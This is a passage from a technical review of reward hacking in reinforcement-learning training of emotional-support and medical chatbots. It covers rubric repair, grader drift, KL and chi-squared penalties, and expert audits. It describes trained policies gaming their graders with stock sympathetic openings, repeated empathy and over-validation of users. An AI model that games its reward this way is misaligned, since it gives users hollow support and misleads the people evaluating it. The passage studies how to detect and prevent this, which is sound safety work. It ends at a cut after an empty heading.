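The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 real user queries to chatbots. Policies trained with repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with the original models and four other ways of writing rubrics. They also had the highest average on HealthBench-Hard, ahead of the next-best method by 0.6, 1.5 and 0.8 points. Because physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, this result is useful evidence that the policies did more than satisfy their own rubrics.

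This is only indirect evidence about overfitting. With 128 queries per update and three passes through the data, each policy received about 47 updates. In the medical runs used to test rubric dropout, the reference score did not peak until around step 240. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared finished policies and did not track whether scores declined late in training, so longer runs would be needed to show whether repaired rubrics prevent such a decline.

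Rubrics can also change during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe one method that adds criteria after comparing the policy's replies with reference replies, and another, EvoRubrics, that updates the policy and a rubric-writing model together at every step. These methods can respond to tricks that no attacker predicted, but only after the policy produces them. Repairing rubrics in advance can miss such tricks, so a developer could combine the two approaches.

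### When the policy and the grader drift together

Updating a grader during training helps only if the new labels contain information that the old grader lacked. A simple model shows why. Let $e_k$ be the number of points by which the grader overrates a habit in round $k$, let $b$ be the labeller's own error on that habit, and let $a$ be the share of the gap that one round of retraining closes. Then

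$$e_{k+1} = (1-a)\,e_k + a\,b, \qquad e_k = b + (1-a)^k (e_0 - b)$$

Suppose the grader starts by overrating stock sympathy by 1.0 point, and each round of retraining closes half the gap between its error and the error in its labels. If psychologists supply the labels and overrate stock sympathy by 0.1, the grader's error after four rounds is 0.16. If a model judge supplies them and overrates it by 0.6, the grader's error is 0.63, and further rounds won't take it below 0.6. If the grader labels its own training pairs, the labels have the same error as the grader, so its error stays at 1.0.

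The error can also grow if the labelling model itself learns from the policy's latest replies. It may start to label the policy's habits as normal, and $b$ then rises from round to round. An evolving rubric's criteria could gradually turn into a description of what the policy already does.

This joint drift is hard to detect from scores alone. If the developer retrains the reference grader on the same model-made labels, its score converges with the training score, and the gap that normally signals overfitting disappears. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, a narrowing gap did mean improvement, because the reference grader never changed. None of the retraining experiments measured joint drift directly. Wolf and colleagues always had an outside labeller, Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds, and Baldo and colleagues retrained only once.

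New human labels give a wellbeing grader an outside reference point. Long training runs in other fields don't show that it can do without one. Beam's developers, for instance, report that capabilities kept improving as they used more computing power for reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau, but they built the model mainly for coding, reasoning and agentic work, where a program can often check the result.

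The most useful reference for checking an updated wellbeing grader would be a fixed set of conversations with expert judgements, kept out of retraining. If the updated grader matches those judgements less closely than the previous version did, the developer can reject the update. The developer would also need to add new conversations from time to time, because the old ones contain few examples of the policy's latest behaviour.

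### The price of labels and restarts

Expert labels are likely to cost more than the computing. If a psychologist needs two minutes to choose between two counselling replies and charges $100 an hour, labelling 15,000 pairs would take 500 hours and cost $50,000. The 4,000 pairs that Wolf and colleagues used over four rounds would take about 133 hours and cost about $13,300. Checking a grader against 300 pairs would take ten hours and cost $1,000, so regular checks would be much cheaper than regular retraining with expert labels.

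Adv-RM uses extra computation instead of human labels. Bukharin and colleagues report 672 hours on A100 GPUs for two rounds of attack and retraining plus training the final policy, compared with 224 hours for conventional training. At an assumed $2 per hour, the extra 448 hours would cost about $900.

RubricArmor needs neither labels nor a restart. A round with a successful attack and an accepted repair takes at least six model calls, counting each verifier check as one. Seven such rounds for each of 2,000 prompts would take at least 84,000 calls, but the rounds end early for more than half of the prompts. The developer can also reuse the finished rubrics in every later run.

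Restarting the policy from the base model each round multiplies the compute needed for training. Wolf and colleagues' four rounds took only about 35 hours on one A100 per seed because their models were tiny. Each round trained the policy for 6,000 steps, so with restarts, the final policy had trained for only the last 6,000 of the 24,000 steps. Four rounds of the counselling run would need 409,600 rollouts instead of 102,400, and the first three policies would be used only to supply replies for the next reward model.

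## Holding the policy close to a reference model

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model that training started from. It leaves the grader unchanged, whereas better graders, other penalties and retraining all change the reward. The reasoning is that a grader is most reliable on replies like those it was built to judge, so a policy whose replies stay close to those should find fewer mistakes to exploit. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues present this penalty as part of the standard objective for training on human preferences, and note that training on AI feedback has the same mathematical structure.

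### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt $x$, the divergence of the policy $\pi$ from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the average log-ratio of their probabilities over the replies that the policy writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Identical models have a divergence of zero. A policy that writes only the kind of reply that made up a tenth of the reference model's output, and otherwise changes nothing, has a divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats. Training then maximises

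$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ is the price of one nat in units of reward. To find the best policy, define a reweighted version of the reference model, with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

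$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the reference model with every reply's probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaled. If a habit adds $\Delta$ to the reward of otherwise equal replies, its odds at the optimum are $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times its odds in the reference model.

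The optimal policy must do at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference model, so $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference can't exceed the reward it has gained. A rubric score between 0 and 1 can rise by at most 1, which caps the divergence at $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the cap is 100 nats.

### The price of a stock opening

Suppose 1% of the reference model's replies open with a stock phrase, and training raises that share to 60% without changing how the policy continues after either kind of opening. The divergence for the whole reply is

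$$0.60 \log\frac{0.60}{0.01} + 0.40 \log\frac{0.40}{0.99} \approx 2.46 - 0.36 = 2.1 \text{ nats}$$

Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of the reference model's replies and 60% of the policy's, and the two models otherwise behave alike. The KL divergence is then about 2.1 nats, so with $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty is about 0.02 of reward. If the grader wrongly adds 0.3 to each reply with the phrase, the average reward rises by 0.59 × 0.3, or 0.18, more than eight times the penalty. Even if the policy used the phrase every time, the divergence would be only log 100, or 4.6 nats, for a penalty of about 0.05.

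Opening a reply with "I'm here for you" adds little to the penalty because a reply's divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, and this habit changes only the first few. After that, the policy can continue exactly as the reference model would have. Some implementations average the penalty over tokens instead of summing it, which would reduce the 2.1 nats to about 0.01 in a 200-token reply.

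A real improvement can incur a much larger penalty. For the woman who is up every night with her mother, a policy might learn to ask which nights are worst and to help her work out a rota with her sister. If that changes the wording throughout a 200-token reply, at an average of 0.15 nats per token, the divergence is 30 nats. The penalty is then 0.3 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 3.0 at $\beta = 0.1$. No rubric score can offset a penalty of 3.0, while the stock opening's penalty at the same $\beta$ is 0.21.

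Good replies don't always incur a large penalty. If the reference model already writes the rota reply one time in 20, a policy that always wrote it would incur a penalty of only log 20, or about 3 nats. The penalty measures how unusual a behaviour is for the reference model, not whether it helps. Chat models often open warmly, but they less often give detailed help fitted to one person's situation.

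The penalty works well against gibberish. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched automatically for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would score highly. Using their best sequence in just 1% of replies would increase the KL divergence from the reference model by more than 13 nats, because that model would almost never write it. The average reward would rise by only about 0.02.

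A tight limit on divergence may even push a policy towards shallow features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Policies with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length than policies with a larger one.

### What the first measurements found

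The standard curves come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the reference grader and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies to general instructions. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of those pairs and optimised a policy against them, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning with PPO. They expressed the reference score as a function of $d$, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy:

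$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods, and the score starts at zero. The researchers chose the first formula from results with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. In the second formula, the score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the peak came later and was higher. More preference data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

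Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, the researchers varied the penalty's strength, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given distance from the initial policy, the reference score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the run settle at a shorter distance, so it affected quality in the same way as stopping early. The training score at that distance was higher than without the penalty, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

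If it holds, the recovered share of a KL penalty can reach 100% but not exceed it, because the penalised run only reaches reference scores that the plain run also passes through. Later experiments with reward models fit this reasonably well. A strong KL penalty prevented the collapse in the single-grader runs of Eisenstein and colleagues and of Coste and colleagues, though in Coste's runs it also lowered the reference score.

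Gao and colleagues also caution against using KL to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. They add that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour with little increase in KL, and the stock opening is one such change.

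### Graders with rare, enormous errors

The curves describe typical runs. Kwa and colleagues found that what a KL penalty can guarantee depends on how often the grader makes extreme errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose the chance that one of the reference model's replies scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A policy could raise the share of replies scoring above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand. Those replies score 2,000 on average, so this adds about two points to the average reward, while the policy's divergence from the reference model is only 0.006 nats. Raising the share scoring above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million adds about as much reward, with a divergence of only 0.00001 nats. The policy can therefore reach an enormous average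 reward while leaving nearly all its replies unchanged.

The main theorems make this precise:

| Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| Scores are heavy-tailed under the reference model, with a finite mean, and depend only on the finished text | Some policy has an average score as high as you like and a divergence as small as you like |
| Scores are light-tailed | A limit on divergence also limits the average score, and the gain shrinks to zero with the divergence |
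| The score is true quality plus an independent error, both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the score's distribution is continuous | The optimum's true quality grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero |

When the grader's errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, the policies in the first row are no better than the reference model in the limit. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They don't claim that training necessarily finds such a policy. The scores of the two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, including on 16,000 texts written by a chat model.

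A rubric score between 0 and 1 has no tail, so the catastrophe cannot occur. The reassuring third result does not apply either, because it requires unlimited quality and errors that are independent of quality. In emotional support, errors and quality are probably linked, because good replies often contain the warm phrases that a grader overrates. A developer cannot use either theorem to predict whether a bounded wellbeing score will rise and then fall.

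By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs between two policies by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. To guarantee that true quality falls by no more than 0.1, a developer would have to keep the divergence below 0.02 nats. This would hold the stock opening to about 3.5% of replies, but it would also limit any improvement to 0.1. At 2.1 nats, the bound is above 1, so it does not limit the change in quality.

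### Charging more for rare behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a different penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume only that the training score and true quality have a positive correlation $r$ on the starting policy's behaviour. They call it reward hacking when optimisation leaves true quality below the starting policy's level, which is a stricter criterion than a fall from a peak. The medical policies whose appropriateness fell far below the untrained model's would meet this criterion, but the runs whose HealthBench score declined but stayed above its starting value would not.

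In place of KL, they use the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y|x) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

A short derivation for single replies shows why. Let $u$ be the training score and $v$ the true quality, each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference model. Then $u = r v + \sqrt{1-r^2}\, w$, where $w$ is the part of the score unrelated to quality, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of $w$ under any other policy to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

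$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right)$$

If the bracket is positive, true quality has improved. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the objective as the bracket multiplied by the score's standard deviation $\sigma$, which makes the penalty $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The guarantee requires a known correlation and a finite divergence, but not light tails or independent errors.

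For the stock opening, $\chi^2$ is about 35 and its square root is 5.9. If $\sigma = 0.2$ and the correlation is a high 0.9, the chi-squared penalty is 0.52, compared with 0.02 for the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.01$. The chi-squared penalty is well above the 0.18 gained from the phrase, so the phrase would not spread to 60%. Chi-squared is stricter because it grows with the ratio of the two probabilities, here 60, whereas KL grows with the ratio's logarithm.

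A chi-squared penalty is the same for flattery and useful behaviour if they are equally rare in the reference model's replies and receive the same reward. It therefore makes training more cautious but no better at distinguishing help from flattery. Another problem is that the correlation between a grader's scores and how users are doing a month later is unknown. Psychologists could rate a sample of the reference model's replies, but this would only estimate how well the grader tracks their judgement.

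Laidlaw and colleagues also measure divergence differently, comparing the situations that two policies bring about as well as the choices the policies make in each one. In a long conversation, those situations would include the user's later messages. A policy that led people to ask for more and more reassurance would be penalized for the change in their messages, even if each of its replies was ordinary for the situation.

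Their method outperformed the usual KL penalty in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar regulation, and in training a language model on learned preferences. It was also less sensitive to the choice of penalty weight. These results support the theory, but three of the four tasks involve no conversation, and the fourth used a preference model as its grader, which is different from a rubric judge.

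### The penalty in current empathy and counselling training

Recent training recipes in this field rely mainly on restraints other than a KL penalty. In *RLVER*, which trains empathy with simulated users, Wang and colleagues describe their GRPO updates as KL-free. They used a bonus for varied output and an imitation term to keep the policy from fitting the simulator's quirks. In *PERM*, which also used GRPO and rewards empathy with four judges, Wang and colleagues list a length penalty but no KL weight among their training details. Each token beyond 768 lowers the reward by 0.001, so 100 extra tokens lower it by 0.1, about five times the KL penalty for the stock opening at $\beta = 0.01$. A penalty aimed at a known fault can be far stronger than a general one without heavily penalizing everything else.

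*RLVER* contains the closest thing to a comparison. When the policies wrote out their reasoning, the GRPO policy's empathy ratings rose faster over the first 90 steps, then wavered and fell slightly after step 120, while the PPO policy's kept rising. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's KL-free updates and PPO's adaptive trust region, which limits the size of each update. But the trust region keeps the policy close to its own recent version, not to a fixed reference model. The two algorithms also estimate advantages differently, and PPO sampled one conversation per scenario while GRPO sampled four. The final benchmark scores are inconclusive because the paper reports both 77.7 and 72.0 for the GRPO policy, against 79.2 for PPO. They are also poor evidence on overfitting, since the same model played the simulated user in training and evaluation by default.

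The counselling runs of Baldo and colleagues included a KL term, but the policy still came to open most replies with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues write that the default loss of their training software combines a clipped update with "the KL regularizer of Kimi K2.5", a model from Moonshot AI. They give neither the weight of the term nor the model from which divergence is measured, and what the result implies depends heavily on which model that was.

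If the term measures divergence from the recent policy that wrote the rollouts, it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move in total. Suppose the stock opening spreads from 1% to 60% of responses in 50 equal steps on the log-odds scale. The divergences between successive policies add up to less than 0.07 nats, while the divergence of the last policy from the first is 2.1 nats. This reading seems more likely because the software pairs the term with a clipped update and training used rollouts up to eight steps old, so it was important to keep the policy near the version that wrote them. If the term does measure divergence from a fixed reference model, its weight was too low to stop the habit. Either way, the runs don't show that a strong penalty against a fixed model would have failed.

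None of these three papers varies the strength of such a penalty under a model judge, so the best evidence on strength still comes from reward models trained on general preferences, and it doesn't carry over directly. The effect of a given weight depends on the scale of the reward. If a developer adds the KL term after GRPO has divided the rewards by their standard deviation, and that deviation is 0.1, a weight of 0.01 restrains the policy only as much as 0.001 would on the original scale.

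### When the reference model already flatters

Staying close to a fixed reference model also preserves that model's faults. Suppose the reference over-validates users in 70% of its replies, agreeing with every complaint about the sister, and the grader correctly deducts 0.1 from those replies. The formula for the odds gives the share of such replies at the optimum. The next table compares this share with that of the stock opening, which starts at 1% of replies and wrongly earns 0.3.

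| $\beta$ | New habit: stock opening | Old fault: over-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 70% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 59% |

A $\beta$ large enough to keep the new habit rare leaves most of the over-validation in place, even though the grader correctly penalizes it. If the grader didn't detect over-validation at all, the share of over-validating replies would stay at 70% for every $\beta$.

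Real starting models have such faults. *PERM* gives the example of Emily, a stay-at-home mother who writes that her baby is sleeping and the house is peaceful. The reply from the untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, calls this wonderful and asks about her special plans for the quiet time, missing the tiredness the scenario implies. After training, the policy's reply acknowledges that such moments can be "a little bittersweet". The counselling policy also showed some of the 20 listed habits before training, and holding it exactly to its starting model would have preserved them.

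Developers can correct the reference model before using it, for instance by fine-tuning it on replies that psychologists have approved. Replacing the reference model with the latest policy during training is riskier, because the policy is then no longer penalized for habits it has already learned.

### What the anchor costs

The penalty needs no extra grading calls, but it does require a second model to compute the probability of every token the policy writes. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes of memory, and the counselling policy, with 35 billion parameters, takes up 70 gigabytes. Developers who train only a small set of added weights, as the *PERM* researchers did with LoRA, can avoid the second copy because switching those weights off restores the original model.

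The extra computation is modest because the reference model processes each finished reply in a single pass. A run the size of the counselling experiment, with 102,400 rollouts of 3,000 tokens including the conversation, would require it to process about 307 million tokens. The counselling model activates about 3 billion parameters per token, so at two operations per parameter the total is roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 80 minutes. The chi-squared method of Laidlaw and colleagues also requires a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

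Choosing the penalty's weight takes more compute, because a developer has to do a separate training run for each value and compare the results with a reference grader. Trying four values would take 409,600 rollouts instead of 102,400. If the penalty works like early stopping, a single unpenalised run with regular reference grading would reach the same peak reference score with a quarter of the rollouts.

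The largest drawback of a KL penalty may be that it prevents improvement. In *RLVER*, the untrained model scored 13.3 out of 100 on the emotional-support benchmark, and 76% of its conversations ended with the simulated user's emotion score below 10. The best policy scored 79.2, and by step 350 it had moved from bulleted advice to free-flowing conversation. The simulated user's scores may exaggerate the benefit, but a KL penalty strongly discourages a change of style that runs through every reply. A developer who starts from a model that gives poor emotional support and sets the penalty's weight high enough to suppress a stock phrase may end up with a policy that still writes bulleted advice.

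## Expert audits of high-scoring conversations

A KL penalty discourages unusual replies whether they are good or bad. Telling the good ones from the bad requires a reader who knows what a good reply looks like, so developers have experts audit them. If the experts find a fault that the grader misses, the developer changes the reward. Language models can run a similar search of training logs for a few cents, but they may miss the same faults as the grader.

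### Why auditors read the highest-scoring conversations

A conversation can score highly because it is good or because the grader overrates it. Suppose its score, measured from the average, is $s = q + e$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is the grader's error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, the average error among conversations that score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\; s$$

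where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If these are equal, half of any high score is error on average. The grader then overrates the top 5% of conversations by about 1.5 standard deviations of its error, while the average error in a random sample is zero. Training also reinforces high-scoring replies, so mistakes there are the ones that spread.

Auditing top-scoring conversations can take much less work than auditing a random sample. If a fault appears in 2% of top-scoring conversations but only 0.5% of all conversations, an auditor must read 149 top-scoring ones, or 598 random ones, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

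The highest raw scores may come mostly from easy prompts. GRPO compares replies within groups that share a prompt, so auditors should read the best-scoring reply from each group.

Auditors also need a random sample, because the top-scoring conversations alone can't show whether the grader rewards a habit. Suppose 20 of 50 top-scoring replies repeat the user's feelings back at length. If 19 of 50 random replies do the same, the policy generally writes that way. If only 5 do, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 46, and the grader is probably rewarding the habit or something that goes with it.

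The comparison fails once a habit appears in nearly every reply, because both samples then contain it. Auditors would still see the change if they also read a few of the starting policy's replies to the same prompts.

### An audit step by step

A full audit might run as follows, with invented numbers:

1. The developer draws the best-scoring reply from each of 100 groups, 100 random replies from the same stage of training, and 50 replies from the starting policy.
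2. The developer removes the scores and any sign of which sample a conversation came from, then shuffles the conversations.
3. Each expert reads alone, describes any fault in their own words, and only then goes through a list of suspected faults.
4. The developer applies a rule fixed in advance. For example, the reward must change if two experts confirm the same fault and it is at least twice as common in the top-scoring sample as in the random one.
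5. The developer adds a criterion, penalty or veto, resumes training from a checkpoint that predates the habit, and repeats the audit.

Hiding the scores matters because an expert who knows a reply scored 0.95 may look for reasons to agree, or hunt for a flaw. Experts also need to describe faults before they see the list, because it contains only the faults that somebody already suspects.

The developer can also test the auditors by showing each expert a few conversations twice to check their consistency. Adding conversations with planted faults gives a rough estimate of how often the expert detects faults. An expert who finds 12 of 20 planted faults has an estimated detection rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%.

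The repeat audit should again begin with open descriptions. An auditor checking only for the counselling policy's "Okay", for example, would have missed the "Got it" that replaced it.

### Repeated sympathy in Doctor-R1

The main published example comes from medical training. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor-R1*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to question simulated patients and reach a diagnosis. The policy started as Qwen3-8B, and two other copies of that model played the patient and graded the conversation. After each of the policy's turns, the grader scored eight qualities $S_i$ from −5 to +5. Safety, reasoning and medical accuracy had a weight of 1.0, information gathering 0.8, completeness and faithfulness to a real doctor's reply 0.7 each, and empathy and humility 0.5 each. The weights add up to 6.2, so the reward for a turn was

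$$R_{\text{turn}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{5 \times 6.2}$$

A veto replaced this with −1 if the safety score was negative, and with −0.75 if the score for reasoning or accuracy was.

Throughout training, the developers read about 50 high-reward conversations a day. Early on, they found the policy repeating empathetic statements, which raised its empathy score but gave the patient little information, so they adjusted the weights and the veto. They also sampled low-reward conversations, which can reveal good replies that the grader scores too low.

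Under the final weights, a reply with perfect scores for safety, empathy and humility and zero for everything else earns 10/31, or 0.32. The veto doesn't apply, because a score of zero isn't negative. With equal weights, the same reply would earn 0.38, so the lower weights reduce its reward only slightly. They reduce the reward for further sympathy by a larger proportion, since an extra point for empathy adds 0.016 instead of 0.025. Lai and colleagues don't give the earlier weights, so the size of their actual correction is unknown.

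One published example shows a high-scoring reply that an auditor could still object to. A woman with a suspected narrowing of the artery to her kidney refused a scan for privacy reasons and asked for alternatives. The policy asked about kidney tests and symptoms but ignored her request. The grader's written critique mentioned the omission, yet the reply scored 0.719 out of 1.

Lai and colleagues write that later reviews confirmed the changes had worked, but they don't give counts of the repeated statements or report a control run without the reviews, so the recovered share is unknown. Their closest experiments to such a control removed parts of the reward. Without the veto, the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.8% to 1.8%, and the empathy score fell from 4.39 to 4.19 out of 5. If the veto had been limiting repeated sympathy, the empathy score would more likely have risen. These runs test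 the reward that resulted from the reviews, so they can't show how the policy would have developed if nobody had read its conversations.

The paper also doesn't say whether the daily reviewers were clinicians. Anyone can notice repeated sympathy, but recognizing some other faults takes clinical training. In another published example, the policy suggested injections for severe back pain without asking about bladder or bowel control, a standard check for a spinal emergency. The grader flagged that omission, but it was not a reliable substitute for a physician. Lai and colleagues compared it with two licensed physicians on 40 cases and report only that the rank correlation was above 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

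The reviews covered a small part of the run. One pass through 100,000 training dialogues in batches of 448 takes about 223 steps, or roughly ten days at the reported 4,010 seconds per step. At 50 conversations a day, the developers would have read about 500. The policy also trained for about 21 steps between daily reviews, which leaves time for a new behavior to spread.

Doctor-R1's patients were simulated and its goal was a diagnosis, so it provides no evidence about anyone's later wellbeing. But a model giving everyday emotional support would be just as likely to raise its empathy score with empty sympathy.

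### How many conversations to read

Let $p$ be the share of audited conversations that contain a fault, and $d$ the chance that an expert spots it when it is there. If the conversations are independent, the chance of finding the fault at least once in $n$ conversations is

$$1 - (1 - p\,d)^n$$

If 2% of high-scoring conversations contain the fault ($p = 2\%$) and the expert never misses it, reading 50 conversations gives a 64% chance of finding it. A 95% chance requires 149 conversations, or three days for a team reading 50 a day. If the expert spots the fault only 60% of the time, the chance with 50 conversations drops to 45%, and a 95% chance requires 249.

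A clean sample is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Even if a reader who misses no faults finds none in 50 conversations, faults could still affect up to about 5.8% of such conversations, at the 95% confidence level.

The next table converts these numbers into expert time, assuming that each conversation takes five minutes, that experts are paid $100 per hour, and that they miss faults independently of one another.

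| Who reads each conversation | Chance that a fault counts as found | Conversations for a 95% chance | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert who always spots the fault | 100% | 149 | 12 | $1,240 |
| One expert who spots it 60% of the time | 60% | 249 | 21 | $2,080 |
| Three such experts, one report is enough | 94% | 159 | 40 | $3,980 |
| Three such experts, two must report it | 65% | 230 | 58 | $5,750 |

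Three experts can audit the conversations more cheaply by dividing them up and jointly reading only those that one of them flags, instead of all reading everything. If they flag 15 of the 249 conversations, the extra readings take two and a half hours. A random comparison sample of 249 conversations adds another 21 hours, which brings one audit to about 44 hours, or $4,400.

Some habits, such as opening with "Okay", are faults only when repeated, so the same expert has to see them at least twice. If a habit appears in 2% of conversations, an expert who reads 50 has only a 26% chance of seeing it twice or more, and would have to read 236 for a 95% chance. Dividing the conversations among several experts makes such habits harder to notice unless the experts compare notes afterward.

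This kind of sampling is impractical for finding rare harms. To find a fault that occurs in one conversation out of 1,000, even an expert who never missed it would need to review 2,995 conversations, which would take about 250 hours. If the policy behaves badly only with a small group of vulnerable users, as in the experiments of Williams and colleagues, the developer has to select those users' conversations beforehand, for example by searching for mentions of self-harm, and audit them separately.

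### How well experts agree

An audit also depends on experts agreeing on what counts as a fault. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented messages about mental health problems. Four chat models had written 90 replies each. The psychiatrists practised using a shared rubric in a 90-minute session, then independently rated eight aspects of every reply on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had written it.

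The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies. It was between 0.087 and 0.295 for a single psychiatrist, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Averaging several ratings helps. If one rater has a reliability of $r$, the mean of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

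This formula also gives the number of psychiatrists whose average would reach 0.60, the usual threshold for good reliability:

| Aspect of the reply | One psychiatrist | Mean of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 4 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 6 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 7 |
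| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 16 |

Jafari and colleagues doubt that averaging the scores is the right response, because the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for boundaries, and explained in an interview that a reply deserved a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. The average of their scores reflects neither standard. Baldo and colleagues cite this study as a reason not to rely on rubrics, but a reward model trained on experts' choices would have to average over the same disagreements.

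The experts disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where individual ratings differed from the average by about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Audits are therefore likely to be least conclusive for the conversations in which a mistake could do the most harm.

The low correlations may overstate how much the experts disagreed. If all the replies are of similar quality, there is little variation to detect, and the correlation is low even when experts differ by only half a point. An audit of top-scoring conversations could face the same problem, since selecting conversations by score may make them more alike. The study also involved only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States.

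Jafari and colleagues argue that experts who discuss their ratings until they agree may be conforming to the group, and that there may be no correct answer. They recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start rating, reporting ratings by approach, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for more caution.

Comparing top-scoring replies with random ones avoids part of the difficulty. If one psychiatrist scores everything half a point lower than another, that strictness lowers both samples equally and doesn't change the difference between them. Narrow questions should help too, because the answer to "Does the reply repeat its sympathy without adding anything?" depends less on an expert's clinical philosophy than the answer to "How empathetic is the reply?" Neither method resolves disagreements about what users need. If the experts disagree about AI disclaimers,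 for example, the developer has to choose a standard and state it.

Clinicians who worked with OpenAI appear to have agreed more often. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations about severe symptoms, suicide and emotional reliance. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

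Some of the 71% to 77% agreement that OpenAI reports is due to chance. If every clinician rejects half of the replies, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance, and OpenAI's figures are about 42% to 54% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If every clinician rejects only a fifth, two of them would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the same figures are just 9% to 28% of the way. OpenAI doesn't report what share of replies the clinicians rejected, so its figures don't necessarily contradict the psychiatrists' poor agreement.

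The clinicians did agree enough to detect an improvement. They judged 39% to 52% fewer replies undesirable with the new GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o. Automated graders found larger drops. In the emotional reliance category, for example, the share of replies that fell short went from 50% to 3%, a 94% reduction, whereas clinicians found a 42% reduction. The automated comparison used an earlier version of GPT-5 as its baseline and may have used different conversations, so this gap doesn't prove that the graders overstated the improvement. A developer could test this by having experts and graders score the same replies.

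### When training makes faults harder to see

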